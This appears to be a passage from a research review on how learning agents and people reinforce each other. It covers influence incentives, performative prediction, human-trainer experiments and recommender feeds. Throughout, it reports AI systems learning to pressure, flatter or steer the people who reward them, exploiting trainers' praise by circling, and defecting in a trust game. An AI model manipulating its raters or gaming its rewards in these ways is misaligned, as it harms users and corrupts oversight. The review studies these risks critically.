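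A slow agent is more worrying than a frozen one and, in this model, than a fast one. If the agent learns at a tenth of the person's speed, the exponent falls from 2.5 to 0.25, and the threshold in the last row of the table falls from 0.67 to 0.11. An agent that starts by pressing in 30% of its turns now takes over, because it is so slow to give up pressing that the person learns to yield first, and pressing starts to work. Companies often leave a chatbot unchanged for months and then train its successor on what users did in the meantime. If those users have already learned to yield, the training will reward pressing.

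All this assumes that yielding is worthwhile for the person. If the person gives the later cost two fifths of its weight instead of one fifth, A becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Each experience of yielding then weakens the habit, and pressing eventually dies out from any starting point. But if the person begins by yielding to 70% of pressings, pressing climbs from 30% of turns to 71% before it collapses. An early rise or fall in pressing is therefore weak evidence of whether a lasting cycle will form.

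The model does not include intensity, so when pressing takes over, the agent presses more often but no harder. Intensity can rise only if fierce pressing brings the agent more reward than mild pressing, and this does not follow from the person learning to yield. Suppose the payoff from a fierce act is 0.2 lower than from a mild one when the person responds the same way. If the person yields to 90% of both, the average payoff is 0.8 for the mild act and 0.6 for the fierce one, so the agent has no reason to escalate. But if the person gets used to mild pressing and yields to it only 30% of the time, while still yielding to 80% of fierce acts, the average payoff is −0.4 for the mild act and 0.4 for the fierce one. The father who held out against whining and gave in to full tantrums created this kind of difference. Evidence that a chatbot presses more often would therefore not show that its pressing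 is becoming more extreme.

The same equations can describe mutual pleasing, with praise in place of pressing and the user's approval in place of yielding. The parameter c then becomes the penalty when a user dislikes the flattery. The related paper *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user's conviction during conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. It also finds a critical threshold, beyond which the feedback strengthens whatever view the user started with. A threshold in a model shows only that tipping is possible, because its position depends on quantities that someone would have to measure.

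### Rewards for changing the person

The agent in the two-variable model is short-sighted, like TAMER, so it gets no credit for making the person more likely to yield later, whereas an agent that maximises total reward over a longer time horizon does get that credit.

Suppose the person at first yields one time in five when the agent presses, and the odds of yielding rise by 2% with each press. An agent that presses every turn loses at first. After about 70 turns the person yields half the time, and after about 140 the person yields four times in five and the agent has recovered its losses. With the same person and the same reward for each turn, training that counts only the next 100 turns will therefore favour leaving the person alone, while training that counts the next 200 will favour pressing from the start.

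An influence incentive is a feature of training that gives a system more reward if it changes the person who rewards it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. It describes the person by a "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects their ratings, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change this state, which determines how the person scores those actions. The system has influenced the person if the states that follow its actions differ from those that would have followed if it had done nothing. Training contains an influence incentive if every policy that earns the maximum reward influences the person in this sense.

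In the main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so turns him into a believer who awards 100 points for each further theory. Over three steps the system earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, so it gains by converting him, and each additional step adds another 100.

Their main theorem generalises this. If a change in the person is permanent, and the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, then a system with a long enough horizon will always earn more in total by causing the change. It gives up a limited amount of reward to do so, and the gains continue until the horizon. For instance, if the system gives up 10 points to change someone and then gains half a point per step, it has made up the loss after 20 steps.

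Something may have gone wrong even though Bob ends up satisfied. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person can be in one of two states. In the first, the person gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for interfering. In the second, the person gives 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for interfering. The person would rather be left alone in both states. But interference puts the person in the more generous state, so a system that maximizes total points will keep interfering until the last step. Adding up scores from different states assumes that the person uses the same scale in each, and Carroll and colleagues see no general justification for that assumption.

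Using the person's original preferences as the permanent standard does not solve the problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developers measured his preferences, the system would work to keep him that way. Measuring again later might not help either, because Bob would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either reward unwanted influence or leave the system doing almost nothing.

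Their results concern what training would reward, which is only part of mutual reinforcement. A system may never discover the rewarded behaviour. People may also change for reasons other than reinforcement, as Bob would if he simply believed a false story. The examples are small hypothetical cases in which the researchers know exactly how the person will react. Some of the same researchers had explored the idea in a 2022 simulation of a recommender system, but neither work includes observations of real people and a machine reinforcing each other over time.

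### Why short-sighted training is not a cure

Training a system only on immediate reactions removes part of the incentive to influence people. It rules out influence that takes many steps, and it discourages influence that greatly reduces reward at first. The system can still learn forms of influence that raise reward immediately. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today and damages the reader's trust later, but training with a short horizon counts only the click. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies can also learn to influence its raters, because they read each reply before judging it, and flattery or a confident tone can affect their judgement.

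Training can also reward long-term influence in a way the designers did not intend. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent. They tested whether short-sighted learning hides the incentive to change the environment, using a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and adds one point on the next turn. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a turn, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A truly short-sighted agent should still defect, because the benefit of cooperating comes later. Defecting is the desired result because cooperation represents investing in changing the environment.

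Ordinary short-sighted learners passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the agents often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still updated only on immediate rewards, but some cooperated by chance, did well as a result, and were copied, so selection acted on consequences that the individual updates left out.

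Agents sometimes cooperated even when replacement took place after every turn, so selection over a longer period was not the only cause. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous turn, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards, and training can reinforce it as if the present move had caused them. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, had a similar problem without any selection among learners. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial first memory and a chosen starting position. Otherwise it always learned to defect. The result shows that short-sighted training can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

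The same paper includes a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Over 20 runs, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner and changed users' interests more. Some change was inevitable because the researchers had programmed the simulated users to become more interested in whatever topic the service put at the top. The selection in population-based training increased this change, but only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it produced less change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

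To check the explanation, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests but did not work in the news service.

The A/B tests that companies run before a release can act as a similar selection process. Suppose a company trains several versions of a chatbot on ratings of single replies, then launches whichever version brings the most users back after a month. A version that happens to make its users more dependent will have an advantage, even if no individual rating rewarded dependence. Whether this advantage matters would depend on how much the versions differ and how many rounds of selection the company runs.

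A long-term measure can have the same effect within training. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video based on the predicted length of the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining links these choices together. The first version learns which videos lead to long sessions when followed by its own recommendations. The second chooses videos accordingly, which changes the sessions that the third learns from. If the predictions are accurate, this process reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning with a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues add that real predictions are often inaccurate, that the audience changes, and that services adjust their recommendations for other reasons, such as variety. Any of these could weaken the effect.

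### Retraining on people the system has changed

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that alter what they predict, including what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on people who are reacting to the previous version. This is close to the central question about mutual reinforcement, and the theory gives a condition under which the process stabilizes.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a video service. Suppose 60% of a group would watch a documentary if the service's forecast had no effect on them. Because the service promotes what it expects people to watch, each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% raises the share who watch by 0.3 points. If the service forecasts 60%, then 63% watch. It retrains and forecasts 63%, and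 63.9% watch. With further retraining, the share rises to about 64.2% and then levels off at about 64.3%.

The service and its audience each changed in response to the other, but the changes faded because each round was only 0.3 times as large as the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general result. If the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and people do not react too strongly to changes in the model, repeated retraining approaches a single stable point. If people react more strongly, the model may never settle. For example, if everyone does the opposite of what the model predicts, the forecasts can flip between 0 and 1 forever. The process is then unstable, but it isn't escalating, because the swings don't get larger.

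At a stable point, retraining on the latest data would leave the model unchanged, but that does not necessarily make the point a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data no longer contradict the model. They also distinguish two ways a service can predict well, which are learning what people already do and steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In the documentary example, ordinary retraining stops at 64.3%. If the service searched for the forecast with the smallest average error after people had reacted, it would choose 75%, and 67.5% of the group would watch. That forecast is too high, but it makes the audience more uniform, and the gain in predictability outweighs the error. The service therefore has an influence incentive even though it only makes predictions.

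The basic theory does not account for habits. It assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first they had met, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Someone who has spent a year learning to yield will not react like a new user. Later versions of the theory give the environment a memory, which makes them closer to a coercive cycle. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that training on data from earlier versions of the model, as well as the latest, reaches a stable point in more cases. However, stability is not desirable if the system presses constantly and everyone yields.

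### Where the comparison with families strains

A child's habits are shaped by what works on one or two parents, whereas a chatbot serves millions of people and learns mostly from their combined reactions. For the chatbot, q in the two-variable model becomes an average over users. Suppose one user in ten yields to 90% of pressings and the rest yield to 10%, for an average of 18%. A chatbot that treats everyone alike will then learn not to press. But if it can recognise the users who yield easily, pressing them is often rewarded, and it may learn to press only them. The average for the whole population would change little.

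Users also affect one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who decide how much to trust an AI system based on their own experience and what they see others do. In the model, contact between people produced collective overreliance only when feedback also discouraged them from checking the system's answers. A habit of yielding might spread similarly to people the system has never pressed, although the model did not include pressing.

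The timing also differs, because a parent and child both adjust after each quarrel, whereas anything a chatbot picks up within a conversation may be lost when it ends. Personalisation could reduce this difference. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method for adapting an assistant to one person using past chats, without retraining the model. The method treats the user's follow-up messages as attempts to get a more satisfying answer, and tries to extract a lasting preference from them. If such a method also picked up what calmed a user down or kept the conversation going, one person and one assistant could reinforce each other's behaviour on their own. The method aims to serve the user better, and it is only a conjecture that it would reinforce pressing.

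Users, unlike children, can leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online posts, found that some people who noticed sycophancy stopped conversing with AI and used it only for practical tasks. Their leaving should reduce the reward for pressing and flattery if the developer counts them, but it can have the opposite effect if the developer trains only on those who stay. Suppose 50 users yield to 60% of pressings and 50 yield to 20%, and the average of 40% is too low for pressing to increase the agent's reward. If 40 of the less compliant users leave, the average among the remaining 60 rises to 53%, and pressing starts to increase the reward even though no user has become more likely to yield. Krueger and colleagues built this kind of selection into their simulated news service, where the audience usually shrank to a single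 type of user.

Flattery may also keep people from leaving when they have good reason to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models the chance that someone keeps using an AI system whose picture of their values has become outdated:

chance of use = e^(−γ(1 − s)d²)

Here d is the gap between the person's values and the system's model of those values, γ is how much the gap bothers the person, and s is the system's sycophancy, from 0 to just under 1. If γd² is 2, the chance that the person uses the system is 14% without sycophancy and 82% when s is 0.9. The equation assumes that sycophancy hides the gap, so this result isn't evidence that sycophancy has that effect. But it shows how a person's apparently free choice to keep using a system could be a poor guide to whether the system is serving them well.

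Finally, a program has none of the anger that Granic and Patterson thought made family conflicts worse, although a model trained on human writing may still answer hostility with hostility. It also doesn't get tired of shouting, so pressing may have almost no downside for it. In the two-variable model, this means a lower c, which lets the agent gain from pressing at lower rates of yielding. With c at 0.1 instead of 1, and g still at 1, the agent gains once the person yields to about one pressing in eleven. A company can set a chatbot's penalty for pressing, if it can recognise pressing, whereas nobody decides how unpleasant a refusal will be for a child.

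## Experiments in which people trained a learning agent

Researchers can't work out from equations how people respond to a machine that pressures them, but they can test it in experiments. Unlike a child, an agent can be programmed to misbehave on a strict schedule while researchers record every move and watch how its trainer reacts. Most of the experiments so far have used simple games, and few set out to study mutual reinforcement, so it takes some work to tell whether each one tested how people shape the agent or how the agent shapes people.

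### An agent that played worse when ignored

Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, came close to a laboratory test of pressing. Students at the University of Texas at Austin trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris, a game in which the player packs falling pieces into solid rows. After each piece landed, the trainer could reward the agent with one key, punish it with another, or do nothing. The researchers suspected that an agent could get more feedback by playing badly whenever its trainer stopped giving any.

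The researchers randomly assigned students to three kinds of agent, and their analysis covered 79 people. In the greedy group (19 people), the agent always made the move for which it predicted the most approval. In the reactive group (30 people), the agent tracked how often its trainer had responded to recent moves and tended to choose worse moves when responses became rarer. Its measure of attention depended mostly on the latest move. If a trainer had responded to every piece and then skipped one, the measure fell from 1 to 0.2, and a second skip took it down to 0.04. A single response brought it back above 0.8, so the trainer could stop most of the bad play by pressing a key.

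Trainers might respond to bad moves just because people like to correct mistakes. To account for this, Knox and colleagues added a yoked control group of 30 people, each paired with someone in the reactive group. If Anna, in the reactive group, stops giving feedback at piece 100, her agent plays worse, and so does that of her yoked partner, Ben, even if he has responded to every piece. Ben sees about as much bad play as Anna, but he can't stop it. Bad play is much more likely after silence than after feedback for Anna, but about equally likely after either for Ben, so for him the contingency is close to zero. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the contingency and not from the errors themselves.

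Across all 79 trainers, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, but the greedy agents learned to play better than both kinds of misbehaving agent.

The researchers then looked only at successful trainers, whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines a game, because misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. This left 10 people in the reactive group, 16 in the greedy group and 10 in the yoked group. The reactive agents received more feedback than the greedy ones, but the difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1). They also received more on average than the yoked agents, but the paper gives no significance test for this comparison, which is the one that would isolate the effect of the contingency.

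Selecting the successful trainers also undermined the random assignment. It kept 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of the 30 reactive ones, partly because the researchers had to drop anyone whose yoked partner had failed. If a misbehaving agent is harder to train, those who succeeded may have been unusually diligent and might have given any agent more feedback.

Even a clear difference between the reactive and yoked groups would not prove that the trainers had learned anything. A trainer who is distracted half the time might respond to every move when attentive and only to bad moves when distracted. If 20 moves in 100 are bad, and a reactive agent makes all 20 while the trainer is distracted, the trainer responds 50 + 20 = 70 times. A yoked agent's bad moves come at unrelated times, so only about 10 fall in the distracted periods, and the trainer responds about 60 times. The trainer's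 habits are the same in both cases, but the reactive agent's bad moves prompt more responses because they all come when the trainer is distracted. It would be evidence of reinforcement if trainers' lapses in responding gradually became rarer, or if trainers stayed attentive after the agent had stopped reacting to them.

The experiment does not show the agent's half of the cycle. The reactive agent learned Tetris from its trainer, but the researchers had programmed it to misbehave. An agent probably would not have learned to misbehave anyway, because the measure of feedback counted punishments as well as rewards, and an agent that seeks approval gains nothing by provoking punishment. Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer learning. The bad moves may have taught the agents to tell mediocre options apart instead of the best ones, or they may have frustrated the trainers into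 giving worse feedback. The researchers also claim to have established a causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention, but a marginal result in a selected group is too weak to support that claim.

People seem able to train an agent without intending to teach it. In a companion experiment by Knox and colleagues, 27 students knew that the Tetris agent was learning from them, while 30 believed they were judging a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned about equally well. People who rate a chatbot's answers could therefore shape it without thinking about its training. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of systems that learn social and economic rules, warns that people who know their behaviour will train a system may try to sway what it learns.

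An agent can also draw more feedback by showing trainers information about itself, instead of by playing badly. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) placed a bar graph above the Tetris board for some of their 51 participants. The graph showed either the agent's scores in past games or how uncertain it was about each move. Both versions led people to train for longer and give more feedback. The uncertainty graph drew the most feedback, roughly four times as much as no graph, yet the agents trained with it ended up playing worst. The agents trained with the score graph played best, although the differences in final performance were small enough to be due to chance.

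The uncertainty graph may have backfired because of how the researchers calculated uncertainty. They treated the agent as more certain if it had received feedback in a similar position before, whether or not that feedback was good. A trainer could therefore shrink the uncertainty bar with any key press. If people found this satisfying, the graph reinforced pressing keys rather than good teaching. They may also have used the graph to see where the agent needed help. Either way, the agent did not learn to show the graph, so the experiment shows that the graph influenced trainers, but not that the agent and trainers reinforced each other.

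### Rewarding a dog for walking in circles

A learner could also exploit the way people already give praise, without changing their habits. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. After each step, people chose a response from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats). They judged isolated steps, and the researchers then added up what a dog would have earned by walking in a circle that followed the path for three steps, cut through the garden, and returned to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average total was +1.20.

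A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose the owner gives 0.5 for every step along the path or back onto it, and −0.5 for every step into or through the garden. One lap earns

0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

Walking straight to the house takes six correct steps, earns a reward of 3 and ends the exercise. Each lap the dog does first adds 1, so ten laps bring the total to 13. If the dog is maximizing its total reward and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, it should keep doing laps and never go home.

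Whether the agent goes home or keeps circling depends on how far ahead it looks. A short-sighted TAMER agent would go straight to the house, because a step into the garden earns −0.5 while the next step along the path earns 0.5. In this example, a learner that values each step's reward at 90% of the one before also does better by going home, but at 95% it does better by circling forever.

In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people each trained one dog over eight game days, long enough that they might have noticed the problem. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves so that it improved, followed the path perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the circle on day eight. By then people were giving smaller rewards for correct steps, which makes circling less rewarding. In the example, cutting those rewards from 0.5 to 0.2 would bring the total for a lap down to −0.2. But 24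 of the 37 did not cut them enough and still gave the circle a positive total, with an average of +0.67.

All 37 people also thought the dog had responded to their feedback, rating its responsiveness 3.45 out of 5 on average, although nothing they did could affect its moves. Similarly, a user's impression that a chatbot is learning from them would be poor evidence that it is.

*People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger set of experiments, including some in which people taught live algorithms. Some of these algorithms tried to collect as much reward as possible, while others treated each response as a comment on whether the action was correct. Across the experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people were strongly biased towards using rewards as comments. For example, an owner who gives a dog a biscuit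 for a correct step means that the step was right, but a reward-maximising learner would only add the biscuit to its total.

People already have the habit of praising each correct step when they train a learning agent, which lets the agent collect praise for useless behaviour such as walking in circles. An agent that learned to do this would be exploiting its trainer, but the reinforcement would not be mutual, because the agent did not have to teach the trainer this habit.

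### Praise that depends on progress

The rewards in the second dog experiment may have shrunk because people expected more of a better dog, or just because they were tired. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, separated these explanations by showing people the same step from dogs with different histories. Some participants saw a dog that had twice cut through the forbidden area, others one that had twice taken a long way round, and others one that had twice taken the best route. On the third run, every dog took the long way round.

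The first step of that run was identical for everyone. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the step 9.8 on average if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had previously taken the long way round, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route. People praised the step when it was an improvement and scolded the dog when it wasn't. This supports Knox and Stone's conjecture that the way a human trainer rewards an agent changes during training.

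MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

advantage = value of the action − value of the learner's usual behaviour

Suppose a dog's trainer values cutting through the garden at 2, the long way round at 6 and the best route at 10. If the dog usually cuts through the garden, the trainer's feedback for taking the long way round is 6 − 2 = 4. The feedback falls to 6 − 6 = 0 once the long way round is the dog's habit, and to 6 − 10 = −4 once the dog has learned the best route. Real trainers were harsher, since they scolded dogs for merely repeating the long way round, which would get 0 in this example.

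When trainers stop praising a behaviour once it becomes normal, this works against runaway growth. A user who judged a chatbot's flattery in the same way would soon stop rewarding the usual amount, although the chatbot might then earn more praise by flattering the user more. Dog training also differs in having a clear goal, which flattery may lack.

An agent rewarded for improvement might also collect extra reward by getting worse and then improving again. With the numbers above, it would gain nothing, because a lapse from the best route into the garden loses 8 points and the recovery earns 8. But Knox and colleagues found that people gave more reward than punishment overall. If trainers also praise recoveries more strongly than they punish lapses, an agent would gain reward by lapsing repeatedly. The dogs in this experiment followed a script, so the experiment could not test whether a learning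 agent would discover this strategy.

### Algorithms that learned to steer people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an algorithm that had learned how to change people's behaviour, which the Tetris experiment lacked. In their main task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a small reward. The algorithm decided which choices would win, and its goal was to make people prefer one of the squares. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply assign more to the one it was meant to promote.

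The researchers first trained a neural network to predict human choices, using data from 484 people. They then trained the algorithm on this simulated person, rewarding the algorithm each time the simulated person picked the target square. When they tested it on 157 real people, they chose the target 70% of the time. The algorithm rewarded the target early on and assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Once the person had settled on the target, it saved rewards by giving them only occasionally.

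In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The algorithm raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials by reordering the symbols. It received no information about what each person did, so the influence was one-way.

A trust game came closer to mutual reinforcement. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some with the algorithm. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the algorithm chose how much to repay. People generally invested more after a generous repayment, so each side could encourage the other with money. A version of the algorithm trained to make the two sides' earnings equal repaid more, and people raised their investments over the rounds. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and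 repaid nothing in the last round.

These results show that an algorithm can learn to shape people's choices, and that real people's choices then change. But the algorithm and the people did not learn at the same time, because the algorithm's strategy was fixed before it was used on real people. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it unfeasible to train the algorithm on real people, who respond slowly and would have had to supply a huge number of examples. The algorithm reacted to each person's choices in two of the tasks, but no real person's choice made it more likely to use a tactic again. Researchers have since trained language models on simulated users in a similar way.

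A more recent experiment also trained a system on one group of people and then used it on another, but for a helpful purpose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system that chooses what kind of AI help to give people who are selecting exercises for a patient. The researchers collected data on people's decisions, trained the system to improve accuracy or learning, and tested its policies on new participants.

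A person's habit can also grow when the machine doesn't learn. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to steer people in the two-choice task. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their winning program followed hand-written rules. It rewarded the target side in a regular pattern, broke the pattern if the person tried the other side, and resumed it only when the person returned. If people disliked losing the pattern, as the designers assumed, this was a mild form of pressing.

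People chose the target about 70% of the time, and their preference grew during most of the session. The less often they tried the other side, the more easily the program could place that side's rewards on turns when they would miss them. When they did try it, they often won nothing, which made it look even worse. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call this a "vicious circle". People who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Only the person was learning, although a graph of the growing preference could easily be mistaken for mutual reinforcement.

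Individuals also differed widely from these averages. George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, analysed how manipulated rewards affected choices in the two-choice and key-pressing tasks. They classed 36% of people as resistant and found that people's behaviour before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility (correlation −0.60). Such predictions could help an algorithm identify the people who are easiest to steer.

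### When both sides learn

Most experiments that pair people with an algorithm that learns as they interact have aimed to help the two cooperate. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review, includes studies in which people and agents adapt to each other in tasks such as carrying a table with a robot. The outcomes it lists include performance and trust, which are natural measures when the person and the agent share a goal.

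In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people with a simulated robot that was hungry, thirsty or curious. The robot made one of three meaningless sounds, and the person offered it a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear. If the object met the robot's need, the robot received a reward of 1 and responded with a cheerful beep and a gesture. Otherwise it received −1 and made a sad noise. The robot was learning which sound would get it the right object, while the person was learning what each sound meant.

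In the most successful version, the robot made a different gesture for each need, and its average reward rose from −0.11 in the early trials to 0.47 in the last eight. People did worse when the gestures were random, which suggests that they used the gestures as information and not just as a pleasant reward. The score combines both sides' learning. If the robot had settled on its sounds by luck and never changed them, the person could still have improved the score by working out the code. Improvement also stops once the person brings the right object every time, because nothing remains to learn.

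The experiments therefore fall into different groups. The table includes Roy and colleagues' teaching machines, which learned from live pupils what form of encouragement worked.

| Experiment | Did people change in response to the machine? | Did the machine learn to cause the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues, Tetris | Weak evidence, among successful trainers only | No, the researchers programmed it |
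| Li and colleagues, bar graphs | Yes, they trained for longer | No, the displays were fixed |
| MacGlashan and colleagues, dogs | Yes, their feedback depended on progress | No, the dogs followed a script |
| Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, two choices | Yes, their preference grew | No, the rules were fixed |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, three tasks | Yes | Yes, but beforehand and on simulated people |
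| Heikkinen and colleagues, robot | Yes, they learned its sounds | Partly, it learned which sounds worked |
| Roy and colleagues, teaching machines | Yes, they made fewer mistakes | Yes, with live pupils |

The person and the machine changed together only in experiments where they shared a goal. None of these experiments let a machine learn to pressure real people while those people learned to give in. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for studies that follow people and agents over time, and argues that simulated partners cannot replace evidence from humans about learning, trust or autonomy.

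Dezfouli and colleagues suggest a method of designing experiments that could be adapted to fill the gap. If an algorithm fails to produce the intended behaviour in real people, researchers can add the new data to their model of human choice, train the algorithm again, and repeat. Dezfouli and colleagues expected this process to converge in many cases. If the same people returned for every round, researchers could also see whether the participants' habits and the algorithm's tactics continued to strengthen each other. Comparing them with a yoked group, whose algorithm learned from somebody else's choices, would show how much of the change depended on the algorithm learning from each person's own choices.

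## Recommender systems and their users

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their algorithm on simulated people because real ones would have been too slow. Social media companies can use real people because millions of them supply examples all day, and the companies' recommender systems keep learning while those people form habits. If mutual reinforcement between people and machines is common anywhere, a social media feed is a likely place to find it. But feeds are hard to study because a company can change its ranking at any time without telling outside researchers.

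### One turn of the loop

People on X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day, and each person reads only a few hundred. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review, describes how a typical system chooses which posts to show. It removes illegal material, collects candidate posts, ranks them, and mixes in advertisements.

The ranking relies on predictions of how the user will react. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting, replying and lingering on a post for two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Some kinds count for much more than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, report that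 a predicted reply can carry up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a system used only these two predictions, a post's score would be:

score = P(like) + 27 × P(reply)

Suppose a recommender system scores each post by adding a user's predicted chance of liking it to 27 times her predicted chance of replying. A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. An infuriating post about taxes with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83, so it appears first.

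If Maria replies angrily, the system adds the reply to her history, which changes its predictions about her without changing the model. Later the company retrains the model on many users' reactions, which can change the ranking for people who have never argued about taxes. A feed can therefore respond to one person's habits within an evening, whereas ChatGPT's developers took months to produce each major update.

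Maria may be learning too. If strangers like one of her replies, she may reply more often. An occasional good post may reinforce her habit of scrolling. Or she may notice that arguing about taxes brings her more posts about taxes, and stop arguing. Her feelings about the other side may also change without affecting how she reacts to posts. Only some of these changes would keep the loop going, so showing that a feed changes its users is not enough to show that the two reinforce each other.

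### Simulated users with changeable tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built a small version of this loop with simulated users. The researchers wrote the rules by which the users' tastes changed.

The model represented each user's taste and each item of content as a direction on a circle. An item was worth most to a user when the two directions matched, and had a negative value when they were opposite. At each step, the recommender offered a selection, the user picked an item, usually a well-matched one, and the user's taste then shifted. The rule for these shifts came from an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that the content they expect to see will satisfy. For example, someone who moves to a town where every bar plays jazz may come to like jazz.

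All the simulated users started with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more consistent when their tastes were near 80 degrees, and especially near 270 degrees, so that a recommender could earn more engagement by moving their tastes there. They did this to create an incentive to influence users, so the simulation cannot show how common such incentives are on real platforms.

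A company can observe what people choose but not their tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate a user's present taste from what the user had seen and picked so far, using 7,500 recorded sessions of ten steps each. An assumed formula converted each estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusted the network until the predictions matched the recorded picks as well as possible. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the network estimates a taste, simulates a pick from the new recommender's selection, adds that pick to the history, and repeats. A company could do this before exposing anyone to the new system.

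A forecast of how tastes will change does not tell the company whether the change is bad. The researchers got round this by naming some "safe shifts", or paths that they were willing to trust, and measuring how far a recommender pulled people away from them. One path simply kept the user's initial taste. The other was the way the user's taste would have changed with a recommender that picked at random, which they called the natural preference shift. The distance from a safe path is:

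distance = sum over all steps of (engagement under actual tastes − engagement under safe tastes)

Suppose the items a user picks in one step are worth 0.9 to the user as influenced by the recommender, but would have been worth 0.2 to the same user on the safe path. That step adds 0.7 to the distance.

The penalty enters training through the reward:

reward = E[r(current tastes) + ν₁ × r(initial tastes) + ν₂ × r(natural tastes)]

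Here r is the engagement value of the chosen item under each set of tastes, E is the average over possible outcomes, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. The experiments gave all three terms equal weight. An item with values of 0.9, −0.2 and 0.1 therefore scores 0.8, while one with values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 1.7. As a result, the recommender gains little reward from content that people would enjoy only if their tastes changed.

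The table gives the average total for each recommender when it could train directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Value under current tastes | Under initial tastes | Under natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
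| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

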